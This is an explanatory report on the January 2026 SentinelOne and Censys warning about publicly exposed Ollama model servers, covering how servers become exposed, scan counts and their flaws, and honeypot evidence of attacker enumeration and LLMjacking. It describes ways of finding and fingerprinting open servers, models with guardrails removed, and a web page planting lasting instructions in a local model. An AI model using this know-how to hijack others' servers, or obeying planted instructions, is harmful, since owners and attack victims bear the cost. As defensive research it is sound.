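# Criminal hijacking of self-hosted open-weight language models: the SentinelOne and Censys warning of January 2026

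## The January 2026 warning and the terms needed to follow it

On 29 January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys warned that criminals could take over computers on which other people run language models. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one through the company that built it, but some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Over 293 days of scanning, the two companies had found about 175,000 computers that ran such models and that strangers could reach over the internet.

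Vicens's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* broke the story for Reuters, which had the research exclusively. It reported that hackers "can easily commandeer" computers running these models outside the constraints of the major AI platforms, and could then use them to produce spam, disinformation or phishing content (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The trade publication Carrier Management carried the full story, with a longer list of potentially illicit uses: hacking, hate speech and harassment, violent or gory content, theft of personal data, scams and fraud, and in some cases child sexual abuse material.

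Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs intelligence and security research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that the AI industry ignores this "surplus capacity" when it discusses security controls. He said people were clearly already using it, and that some of that use was legitimate and some "obviously criminal".

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, the companies' report by Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro and Silas Cutler, explains the reasoning behind the warning. Companies that serve models to the public have caught criminals and state-backed groups using those models for spam, phishing and disinformation. These providers employ fraud teams, limit how many requests a customer can send and look for signs of abuse. A privately run model that answers strangers usually has none of these safeguards, so an attacker can use it to generate large amounts of text for free.

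### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training produces these numbers, and they determine what the model writes in response to an input. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Each answer uses processor time and electricity, which someone has to pay for.

With a hosted service, the company keeps the model file on its own computers, and the customer sends text and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this a closed model, because the procedure that turns input into output is hidden and the language model may be only one part of it. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can require an account, cap usage, filter inputs and outputs, and ban people. These are the platform safeguards that the January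 warning referred to.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. The same paper's definition requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model works with), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. SentinelOne and Censys most often found models from the Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google) families.

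Reuters and SentinelOne both call such models "open-source". *AI openness*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains why that term is imprecise. A model comes with code, documentation and training data as well as weights, and a developer can release some of these and withhold the rest. "Open-weight" means that at least the weights have been released. The article also notes that after release the developer effectively loses control over how people use the model. The developer has no user accounts to suspend, and anyone with a copy can alter the model, retrain it or build it into a product without the developer's knowledge.

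In the coverage, "guardrails" can mean two different protections. Many developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it. The download does not include the second protection, platform safeguards. Reuters reported that the researchers had found hundreds of instances with guardrails explicitly removed, referring to the protections on the model's own behaviour. The platform safeguards were missing from every machine, not only from those running these instances.

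People have ordinary reasons to self-host a model, which means running it on their own or a rented computer. A hospital, for example, may not want to send patient records to an outside company. Ollama, the free program that SentinelOne and Censys scanned for, makes self-hosting easy. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes going from nothing to a running model with a single command. Quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, means the hardware can be modest. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations that SentinelOne recorded.

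Once running, Ollama listens for requests at a network address, called its endpoint. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach that address. If the owner changes a setting to allow outside connections and no firewall blocks them, the computer becomes an exposed host. Ollama has no login of its own, so it responds to anyone who can reach the endpoint. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who connects can also download more models onto the machine, and copy or delete the ones already there.

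Owners often give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before any user's request, such as to act as a shop's customer service assistant. The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is a little under 2% of all the models they observed, but they had no prompts to judge for the other three quarters.

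A model by itself only writes text. With tool calling, the model writes a structured request, such as an instruction to look up an order number, and other software carries it out and returns the result. Nearly half of the exposed hosts advertised tool calling, which means the model is capable of it but doesn't prove that anyone has connected a tool. Many developers now connect models to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the program on the tool's side of the connection is called an MCP server. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) lists what these servers commonly give a model access to, including file systems, databases, the chat service Slack and the host computer's command line.

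### Two things "hijack" can mean

In the milder sense of "hijacking", a stranger sends requests to someone else's model and keeps the answers. This involves no break-in, because the software handles the stranger's requests just as it handles the owner's. The stranger uses processor time and electricity that the owner pays for, but the owner's files stay private, and the owner can stop the misuse by closing the endpoint. SentinelOne describes this situation under the heading "Resource Hijacking", where it discusses spam, phishing and disinformation.

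The more serious sense is control of the machine, which means running commands on it, reading its files, and installing programs. An open endpoint does not give an attacker this control by default. The attacker also needs either a flaw in the software, such as those researchers have found in Ollama, or a connected tool that the model can be prompted to misuse.

Some cases fall in between. Someone who deletes the owner's models does damage without controlling the computer. SentinelOne also points to models that owners have connected to internal documents. An outsider could ask such a model to summarise the project roadmap without breaking into the file server that stores it.

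Most of what Reuters described requires only the milder sense of hijacking, although the phrase "commandeer computers" suggests the graver one. A spammer, for example, wants the text and has no use for the rest of the machine. Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security include both senses in one definition, which lists theft of computing power and resale of access alongside data theft and movement into a company's internal systems. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* then listed all four in a single sentence.

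Attackers at one decoy, which security researchers call a honeypot, mostly tried to use the model, though some also looked for passwords and keys. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes the experiment, documented in April 2026, in which an investigator made a cheap hobbyist computer pose as a powerful AI server. Visitors' requests included help with a microprocessor's technical documentation and an erotic novel. The investigator also logged numerous attempts to steal credentials from a configuration file, which attackers looked for in one directory after another. According to the same account, no visitor tried to run code on the machine or gain administrator rights. Kaspersky's editors found this surprising and suspected gaps in the logging. Their suspicion seems fair, and the experiment covered only one decoy.

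One attack can also involve both senses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack program whose instructions the security company Symantec captured with a honeypot, or decoy system. The program was built to use someone else's open model to plan break-ins on other computers. Such an attack would use the model owner's electricity and might take control of the other computers from their owners. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so the capture is evidence only of an attempt.

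### How "LLMjacking" came to cover open servers

Much of the coverage uses the word LLMjacking, from LLM, for large language model. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined it in May 2024 for attacks that used stolen cloud credentials rather than open servers. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described attackers who broke into a computer running an outdated version of the web framework Laravel, stole the cloud credentials they found there and used them to reach paid models. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Sysdig concluded that they meant to sell the access to others while the account's owner paid the cloud bill.

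Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) defined the term more broadly, as "an attacker obtaining access to an LLM illegally", with stolen credentials as the most common route. This definition could also cover attacks on servers that require no credentials.

On 28 January 2026, the day before the Reuters story, Cohen and Fogel extended the term LLMjacking to self-hosted models by naming Ollama servers among its targets. The Hacker News then connected the two pieces of research, writing that the hosts SentinelOne and Censys had counted "could be susceptible" to LLMjacking. *Silent Brothers* does not use the term.

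By June, Sysdig was presenting these developments as one continuous history. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) traces it from the stolen cloud accounts of 2024, through a black market in stolen access by 2025, to open Ollama servers as organisations began to run their own models. In the case Clark documents, the server was open, so the intruder could use it without exploiting a flaw in Ollama or stealing a password.

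The meaning of "LLMjacking" is still not settled. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, from September 2026, defines the term as involving stolen cloud credentials but a few paragraphs later applies it to an open Ollama server. Symantec's definition, which Markovic quotes, covers both cases because it describes attackers who "steal access to someone else's AI model".

Because the word is broad, some statistics are easy to misread. Clark describes a black market that brokered billions of stolen tokens (the units in which AI companies bill for text), but that market dealt in access to paid services. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone misuses a self-hosted server.

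IT Brew also relays a comparison with cryptojacking, the practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The victim bears the cost in both cases, but the methods are less alike. A cryptojacker has to get mining software to run on the victim's computer, whereas an open model server is already running the software the visitor wants.

### From "could" to "are being"

Bernadett-Shapiro and Cutler described an opportunity for crime, writing that an attacker "can direct malicious workloads to these hosts". Their method could hardly have supported a stronger claim. A scan shows which models a computer offers, their listed abilities and sometimes their system prompts, but not what other visitors have asked for. A machine used to write large numbers of phishing emails therefore looks much like one that only its owner has used.

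Reuters mostly used "can" and "could" to describe misuse, and its headline called the models "vulnerable to criminal misuse". The exception was Guerrero-Saade's remark about use that was "obviously criminal". He may well have had cases in mind, but neither the Reuters story nor *Silent Brothers* describes one.

Other outlets used stronger wording as they covered the story. The Hacker News wrote that abuse of the exposed hosts "could range from" spam and disinformation to cryptocurrency mining and resale. It added that the risk was not theoretical, citing Pillar Security's work. In that work, Cohen and Fogel reported 35,000 attack sessions on their own honeypots and a marketplace reselling access to models. This is good evidence of scanning and resale, but their account does not mention spam.

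TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide*, which credits The Hacker News as its source, dropped the distinction. The line under its headline reads "Exposed servers are being used for LLMjacking", and its summary says attackers are using them to generate spam and malware content. The article names Pillar only further down, so a reader who stops at the summary would take this for a finding about the 175,000 machines.

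The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports about harm from AI, made the strongest claims. Its entry, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, has a summary labelled "AI generated". According to the summary, SentinelOne and Censys found that thousands of models "are being exploited by hackers" for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. Reuters had reported *potentially* illicit uses for thousands of deployments. The summary also lists removed safety features as a cause, which Reuters had reported in hundreds of instances.

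The monitor classifies each entry as a hazard, where AI could cause harm, or an incident, where AI has caused harm. According to a second machine-written passage, the article describes no "single discrete incident" but counts as an incident because it documents "ongoing misuse and harm". The page carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

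## How model servers end up open to the internet, and how many there are

According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens by default on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, or "localhost", an address every computer reserves for messages to itself. (A port is a number that identifies which program a message is for.) Ollama also documents that the program has no login. As long as the address is unchanged, this does little harm, because other machines can't reach the program and anyone who can already run programs on the machine could use the model anyway.

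Owners have ordinary reasons to make Ollama accessible over a network. The model often runs on a powerful desktop while the person who wants to use it is on a laptop or phone. To use Ollama with Home Assistant, free software for running a smart home, users must install it on a computer in the house and make it accessible over the network. Home Assistant's guide refers them to Ollama's own instructions, which come down to changing one setting, OLLAMA_HOST. The new value is usually 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network address the computer has. Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows* says the job takes under two minutes. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, says the change "turns an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API" (an API is the interface through which programs send requests).

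Who can reach the model under the new setting depends on where the computer is. A home router normally discards connections that start outside, so only the household can reach the model unless someone also sets the router to forward the port. A rented cloud server usually has its own public address, so the same setting opens the model to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks it. Ollama gives no warning in either case.

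Many people run Ollama in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, isolated from the rest of the machine. With Docker, the best-known container software, outsiders cannot reach the program until the owner "publishes" one of the container's ports. The standard command in Ollama's documentation publishes port 11434 with no limit on who may connect. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing is "insecure by default", since it opens the port to the outside world as well as to the host computer. An owner who copies Ollama's command therefore opens the port to outsiders without changing any setting, and Ollama's localhost default does not protect them.

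The owner can prevent this by writing 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number when publishing it. A firewall may not help. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often carry strangers' traces"), points out that Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall. An owner can therefore block the port in ufw and still have an open server.

Some owners leave Ollama on localhost and put another program in front of it to pass on requests from outside. Ollama's documentation has examples for the web server nginx and for two tunnelling services, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. None of the examples includes a login, and Cornelißen tells readers to add one. Other software can also open Ollama on its user's behalf. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Nvidia's NemoClaw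 did so in one of its Windows set-ups, and a malicious web page could use this to plant lasting instructions in the model. An internet scan would not count such a machine if it sat behind a home router.

### The missing login

Users have been asking Ollama for a built-in login since October 2023. LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for exposed systems, traces these requests through Ollama's public code repository in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and calls the project's response negligence. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a simple password check. Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested handling logins "with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". In January 2025 a collaborator closed another request, saying that Ollama is an inference engine and that outside projects supply the rest.

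Ollama's founder explained in December 2024 why the software leaves logins to proxy servers, saying that organisations check identity in many different ways and that existing proxies already handle them. LeakIX accepts that a proxy works but argues that "nobody does it", citing its own count of 12,269 open servers as proof. That count leaves out servers behind a working login, so it cannot prove the claim, and the number of owners who added a login is unknown.

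LeakIX also compares Ollama with three database programs whose makers tightened their defaults only after attacks. In the starkest case, attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms. Redis, another of the three, has refused outside connections since 2016 unless the owner explicitly allows them. The comparison fits the container command much better than a plain installation of Ollama. By LeakIX's own account, Redis and MongoDB originally accepted connections from anywhere as soon as someone installed them, whereas a plain installation of Ollama does not.

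### What ten months of scanning recorded

Censys connects to addresses across the public internet and records which software responds. For the January 2026 report, SentinelOne and Censys collected 293 days of these records for hosts running Ollama. They had 7.23 million observations, each a record of one host at one time, from 175,108 hosts. The hosts were in 130 countries and on 4,032 autonomous systems, which are separately run networks such as those of an internet provider, a cloud company or a university.

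That works out at about 41 observations per host, but few hosts were close to that average. SentinelOne describes a large population of hosts that appeared only briefly and a much smaller one that persisted. The report gives figures for these two extremes, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for the hosts in between.

| How often the scan recorded a host | Share of hosts | Number of hosts | Share of observations | Average observations per host |
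|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times | 13% | about 22,800 | nearly 76% | about 240 |
| 2 to 100 times | 51% | about 89,300 | about 23% | about 19 |
| Once | 36% | about 63,000 | under 1% | 1 |

The top row, 13% of 175,108 hosts or 22,764, is the "persistent core" of 23,000 hosts in the report's summary. Those hosts produced 76% of the 7.23 million observations, or about 5.5 million, roughly 240 per host. If the scanners recorded each reachable host about once a day, a typical host in the core was open on four days out of five. SentinelOne does not give the scanning interval, so this conversion is a plausible guess.

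SentinelOne also identifies about 5,000 hosts, less than 3% of the headline total, that combined high capability with high availability. On average, they were up 87% of the time and had 1.8 models running. This group matters more than the headline total to someone who wants a dependable supply of free text.

### Why 175,000 is not the number open on one day

The total is cumulative, so a server that was open for one afternoon in April and another that was open for a week in November each add one to it. The report does not give a daily figure, but dividing its 7.23 million observations by 293 days gives an average of roughly 24,700 open hosts a day, or fewer if the scanners recorded some hosts more than once a day.

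Censys's *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a similar result from a direct count. On a single day in September 2025, the company's scanners found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. That day falls within the period of the longer study, which has monthly figures from March to December. The agreement supports the estimate, although both numbers come from Censys's scanners and so share any errors those scanners make.

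The two companies do not explain how they decided that two observations belonged to the same host. Internet scanners usually identify hosts by IP address, which can make the count too high. Many home internet providers periodically change a customer's address. A desktop that stayed open throughout the study and changed address once a month would count as about ten hosts, most of them apparently short-lived. Cloud companies also recycle addresses, so a customer who deletes a server and starts another can add a second host to the total. The count could also be too low, because several machines in one office can share a public address and count as one host.

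On balance, changing addresses probably inflate the total, and they may account for a good part of the 36% that the scan recorded only once. Nobody has published a corrected count. The 175,000 figure is more accurately described as a count of addresses than of computers. The count for the persistent core is less likely to be inflated this way, because a host had to keep the same address for more than 100 observations to be included.

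Decoy servers, or honeypots, are a different problem, and they affect the core most. Censys became suspicious when it found over half of the hosts in its September snapshot on a single Amazon network. More than 70% of that network's hosts ran 49 or more services, while no host at the German company Hetzner, the next largest, ran more than 26. A real server rarely runs so many services, but a honeypot can use them to attract attackers with different targets. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600, half of the original number.

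The January report does not mention any such filter. If its data include the same decoys, they are probably mainly in the persistent core, because people who run decoys keep them switched on. In the worst case, some 10,000 of the 23,000 servers in that core could be decoys. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, because Censys's crude cut-off would have discarded a busy genuine server and kept a simple decoy. Still, the filter halved one count, which raises serious doubt about another count from the same scanners. SentinelOne and Censys could resolve that doubt by saying whether they applied a filter.

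### Where the machines were

The hosts were concentrated in places with many data centres. Virginia, which has a lot of cloud infrastructure, had 18% of the US hosts. Beijing had 30% of the Chinese hosts, and Shanghai and Guangdong together had another 21%.

SentinelOne gives two figures for the share of hosts on home and telecom networks, 56% and 32%, because it classified the hosts in two ways. When it sorted them by type of autonomous system, 56% (about 98,000 hosts) were on fixed-access telecom networks, a category that includes consumer internet providers. It also grouped the same hosts into broader tiers of infrastructure, where "Telecom/Residential" made up 32% (about 56,000 hosts), the same share as the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

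SentinelOne says both classifications are accurate and attributes the gap to the difficulty of classifying networks, but its report does not list which networks changed category. A likely reason for the changes is that telecom companies also rent out servers. A machine in a telephone company's data centre counts as telecom if networks are sorted by operator, and as cloud if they are sorted by type of equipment. Both methods also left many hosts unlabelled, 19% in the first and 16% in the second. So between a third and a little over half of the addresses were on networks of the kind that serve homes, and an unknown number of those were not in anyone's home.

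Counts taken at one moment find a larger share of servers in the cloud than cumulative counts do. Censys found its September hosts concentrated at hosting companies. LeakIX wrote of its own 12,269 that "these aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and named the four largest hosts as Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo. Those four held only about 4,100 of the servers, or a third, so the figures don't fully support the claim. The difference from the January study still makes sense, because a cumulative count keeps adding home machines as they come and go or change address, while a snapshot catches mostly machines that are always on. SentinelOne saw the same pattern in its own data, where the total looked residential but the always-on machines behaved like cloud services. Home machines stored more models on average but were less often running one when scanned.

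### What they ran

Llama ranked first among model families, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelOne counted observations, hosts or days. Most owners kept only a few models. The most common number was two or three, on 41% of hosts, and the average rose from three in March to four by the autumn. About 1.5% of hosts offered 20 or more models. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, just over half of those with more than one model family.

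The models were mostly small. Those with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26% of hosts, followed closely by those with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M appeared on 48% of hosts and was the most common format on every kind of network that SentinelOne compared. Only 19% of the recorded formats were 16-bit, which is closer to the form in which developers usually release models.

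In Censys's September figures, about 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, which a good gaming graphics card can hold, and about 1% took up more than 50. A hijacker who picked an open server at random would therefore probably get a model suited to a home computer. LeakIX, however, mentions a server with a Llama 3.3 model that occupied 42 gigabytes of graphics memory. A model's usefulness also depends on its abilities. In the January study, 22% of hosts offered a model that could interpret images, and 26% offered one trained to reason in steps before answering.

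SentinelOne also worries that, because the open servers run such similar models, a flaw in how a widely used format handles certain text could affect a large share of those servers at once. It does not report finding such a flaw.

### How the other counts compare

Several companies have counted open Ollama servers since September 2025 and found between about 1,100 and 21,100. Their methods differ enough to explain much of the spread.

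In a September 2025 study, now mainly of historical interest, Cisco researchers looked for servers by searching Shodan, a commercial index of internet-connected devices, rather than doing their own scanning. They then sent each Ollama server they found a harmless test question. They acknowledged that this method could find only servers Shodan had already indexed, and that it favoured those on the default port. Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports, so the second limit matters. Cisco's software collected over 1,000 of its 1,139 results in the first ten minutes, which is better evidence of how easy such servers are to find than of how many exist.

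In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Benjamin Marr of the security company Intruder describes using public records of website certificates to collect addresses whose names suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". This produced about two million hosts, of which more than 5,200 had an Ollama interface. Marr calls the sample "merely a slice of what's out there". It would miss servers without a domain name, which probably include most of those on home connections.

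Cornelißen reports that the most recent count, a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026, found 7,675 open Ollama servers. Germany had the most (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). Rapid7 read the list of models on each server but sent no prompts to the models. On more than half of the servers, the lists contained signs that strangers had accessed them.

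| Source | When | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers in the Shodan index | 1,139, of which 214 answered a test question |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama hosts on any port | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys, of which about 1,500 answered |
| SentinelOne | 293 days, ending before January 2026 | Every Ollama host recorded at least once | 175,108 |
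| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| Marr | 2026 | Ollama servers at addresses with AI-related names | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers, from their model lists | 7,675 |

Apart from the January total, each of these counts was taken at or near one moment, and the broadest suggest that around ten thousand genuine servers are open at a time. They do not establish a trend. Rapid7's count of 7,675 could be lower than LeakIX's earlier 12,269 because owners closed their servers after the warnings, or only because the two companies scanned different ports and filtered their results differently. The country rankings also differ, with LeakIX and Cisco both placing the United States first and Rapid7 placing it third.

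The share of servers that answered a question was about 19% for Cisco, 15% for Censys and 31% for Marr. The gap between Marr's figure and Cisco's is not evidence of growth, although Marr compared the two and concluded that the problem is "trending upwards". Marr questioned only servers that listed a model, while Cisco's percentage is of all the servers it found, and it reports that the other roughly 80% had no model loaded.

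All three percentages are better read as minimums, because some researchers' programs may have stopped waiting before a server answered. By default, Ollama removes a model from memory after five idle minutes, and the next question has to wait while the model loads again. Censys sent two short questions to every listed model but could not tell how many of the servers that didn't reply had timed out.

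In October 2026, Censys reported that 267,915 addresses had exposed AI software in July, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. Sabin (2026) reported the increase for the news site Axios in *Companies are building with AI*. The new total is not directly comparable with January's figure of 175,000. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the October figure covers 44 products, including the automation program n8n, which accounts for 113,926 addresses, or 43% of the total. Censys also counted addresses at two separate points in time, whereas the January figure adds up everything seen over a period.

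Model servers may account for little of the growth. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. In July OpenClaw was still the second most common product in the count, and none of those panels could have been in the October 2025 baseline. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, describes most of the exposed software as the supporting software behind chatbots, which includes gateways, databases and connecting tools as well as model servers. Hinton also repeats Censys's caution that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

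### What the scans left unknown

Like the January scan, the other counts do not identify the people who used the servers, though the researchers could sometimes guess what an owner intended a server for. When Censys prompted models to state their purpose, one returned a verse from the Gospel of John, and many of the responses described a mental health aid. Marr sent a one-word greeting and received replies from what seemed to be a health adviser and an assistant for managing cloud systems. These replies came from the small share of servers that responded, and they reflect what the owners planned, not how visitors used the servers.

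A scan also cannot show whether an owner exposed a server on purpose. A university might deliberately open a model to the public, and its server would look the same as one whose owner had copied a command without reading the warning. The list of models on a server is also an unreliable guide to what the machine itself runs, since Cornelißen notes that 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud instead.

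The owners may know no more about how their servers were used than the people who scanned them. LeakIX points out that Ollama does not log requests by default and advises owners to log them through a proxy. Servers behind a proxy that requires a login would not appear in these counts, so many of the counted servers probably never had a record of who used the model in 2025 or for what.

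## How attackers find and catalogue open model servers

Because Ollama keeps no request log by default, most evidence about uninvited visitors to open servers comes from honeypots. These decoys have no real users, so anyone who contacts one is either surveying the internet or looking for something to use. Between October 2025 and November 2026, several companies and one university ran decoys that posed as model servers, and visitors followed much the same routine at all of them.

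### From an open port to an entry on a list

Finding and cataloguing open model servers, which security researchers call enumeration, begins with a scan. A program tries one internet address after another and records which ones accept a connection on a port that model software uses, such as Ollama's 11434. Any program can use any port, so whoever runs the scan then checks that a working model server is there. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI agents, counted about 60,000 of these checks on its decoys between February and June 2026, from 235 addresses. Many were one-word messages such as "hi" or "ping", while others were requests for only the software's version number.

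The visitor then finds out which models the server runs. Ollama gives its list of models to anyone who connects, and Zenity Labs counted about 31,000 requests for such lists from about 1,000 addresses. A listed name doesn't prove which model is running, so some visitors also questioned the model itself. In 446 requests from 57 addresses, in more than four languages, they asked it what it was or who had made it. Others gave it small tasks to see what it could do.

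*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes intruders on decoys that posed as gateways to paid models. The intruders asked which model they had reached, and the answer would let them decide whether to steal the owner's key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. A plain Ollama server may have no such key, so an intruder there mostly has to decide whether the model is good enough to be worth using. For someone who wants a powerful model it usually won't be, since most exposed servers run models small enough for a home computer.

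Finally, the visitor records the result. Decoys rarely capture this step because it happens on the visitor's own machine, but two accidents let researchers see it. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who routed a session of OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, through one of Zenity's decoys. The session exposed a scanner the intruder had built to list open gateways across the internet, and some of its results. *The Coding-Agent Trap* (2026), from the Internet Storm Center (ISC), a warning service run by the training organisation SANS, describes a decoy that someone found and offered to others as a "free" model. A stranger's coding session then reached the decoy, so at least one catalogue of open servers had users besides its author.

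### Scanning the internet or looking it up

One of the two ways to get the addresses is to scan for them, which takes fewer resources than it might seem. Xu and colleagues, a team of four at Nankai University in China, scanned from a single location. They checked port 11434 on every address in IPv4, the internet's older and still dominant numbering system, once a day for a year, missing only three days.

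Attackers can instead search an index that someone else maintains, such as Shodan or Censys. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) write in *Censys* that they released the service in 2015 to help researchers study internet devices, and that it later gained commercial and government users. Such an index helps companies find machines they have left open by mistake, but attackers can use it to find the same machines. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) report in *OllamaDrama* that Shodan listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

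Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security are certain that attackers use these indexes: "They're using Shodan and Censys to find you." Their evidence is mainly that attempts to test a server tended to follow public scanning by a few hours. But they acknowledge that the attackers may run their own scanners, which would produce the same delay.

In a study by Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark, only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses that contacted the decoys ever requested the server's front page, where a visitor who didn't know what was there would naturally start. This hints that some of the others may have looked the decoys up in an index beforehand, but they may also have scanned from one address and followed up from another, or gone straight to requests specific to Ollama. Some attackers probably use Shodan or Censys because it saves them so much work, but neither study shows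 how many do.

An attacker's list of servers soon goes out of date, however it is compiled. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 of them, about 11%, answered on the last day, in February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses answered on only one day, and half answered on five days or fewer. The useful ones are the 10% that answered on at least 90 days, and an attacker can identify them only by checking repeatedly.

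The need to keep checking probably accounts for much of the traffic at the decoys. One address in the Zenity Labs data sent "hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, about 21,000 messages in total. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times to a decoy gateway. If these messages are among the 60,000 checks that the model was working, as their wording suggests, the two addresses made nearly three quarters of those checks. Elzer and colleagues also saw a few addresses keep probing for almost all of the 84 days their decoys ran.

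### GreyNoise's two campaigns

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, published its findings on 8 January 2026, three weeks before the SentinelOne and Censys warning. Its Ollama decoys had recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" since October, and it identified two campaigns.

In one, visitors tried to make the decoys connect to outside addresses they were monitoring. A server that makes the connection has a flaw called server-side request forgery, which can let an outsider send requests from inside a private network. The attempts came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% shared one technical fingerprint, which suggests a common tool. They peaked at Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in two days. GreyNoise judged that the senders were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (bounty hunters earn rewards by reporting flaws), though it thought the scale and timing suggested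 that some were pushing acceptable limits.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* disputes that reading for similar attempts in spring 2026. Other security services had already flagged the sending addresses as malicious, and one address was an exit point of the anonymity network Tor. Both facts are weak evidence, because researchers who probe strangers' machines also get flagged and many people share a Tor exit. Zenity Labs also had only a few dozen requests from three addresses, too few to show who was behind the winter campaign.

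The other campaign was far larger, and GreyNoise told readers it was the one to worry about. From 28 December, two addresses generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88% of all the sessions the decoys had recorded since October. They tried the names of more than 70 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every other major developer, and sent harmless messages to whatever answered. The most common message was "Hi", sent 32,716 times, followed by a question about how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the senders chose bland messages to learn which model was answering without triggering alerts.

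A rarer question, sent 2,024 times, was how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a commentary on the findings, notes that this was a popular social media test for identifying the strongest models. A correct answer suggests an expensive model, so the senders apparently cared about quality.

They were looking for misconfigured gateways, or proxies. A gateway is a program that a company places between its own software and paid services such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It holds the company's API key, the secret string that tells the paid service whom to bill, and adds the key to each request it passes on. If the gateway accepts requests from strangers, they can use a commercial model on the company's account. The January warning concerned different targets, because SentinelOne and Censys counted computers that ran downloaded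 models themselves. So the 80,469 sessions are not evidence that criminals were already probing the 175,000 hosts.

The same search could still have found many of those hosts. Ollama accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and the senders' list included Llama and Qwen, the model families that SentinelOne and Censys found most often on exposed hosts. A real Ollama server might well have answered the question about the states, and the senders would then have known about the server even if they weren't looking for one.

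Ollama has since made the distinction less clear by letting a local installation pass requests on to models in its own cloud. Most of the open servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one such model. If the owner is signed in to a cloud account, an open Ollama server also works as a gateway to those models. Visitors seem to know this, since about 17% of the 56,063 requests to use a model that Elzer and colleagues recorded in summer 2026 named a cloud model.

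GreyNoise concluded that a "professional threat actor" was building a target list. Its best evidence is that it had previously seen attempts from the two addresses to exploit more than 200 known software flaws. Its other argument, that 80,000 requests "represent investment", is much weaker. Over eleven days, they come to about five a minute, which a single cheap rented server can easily handle.

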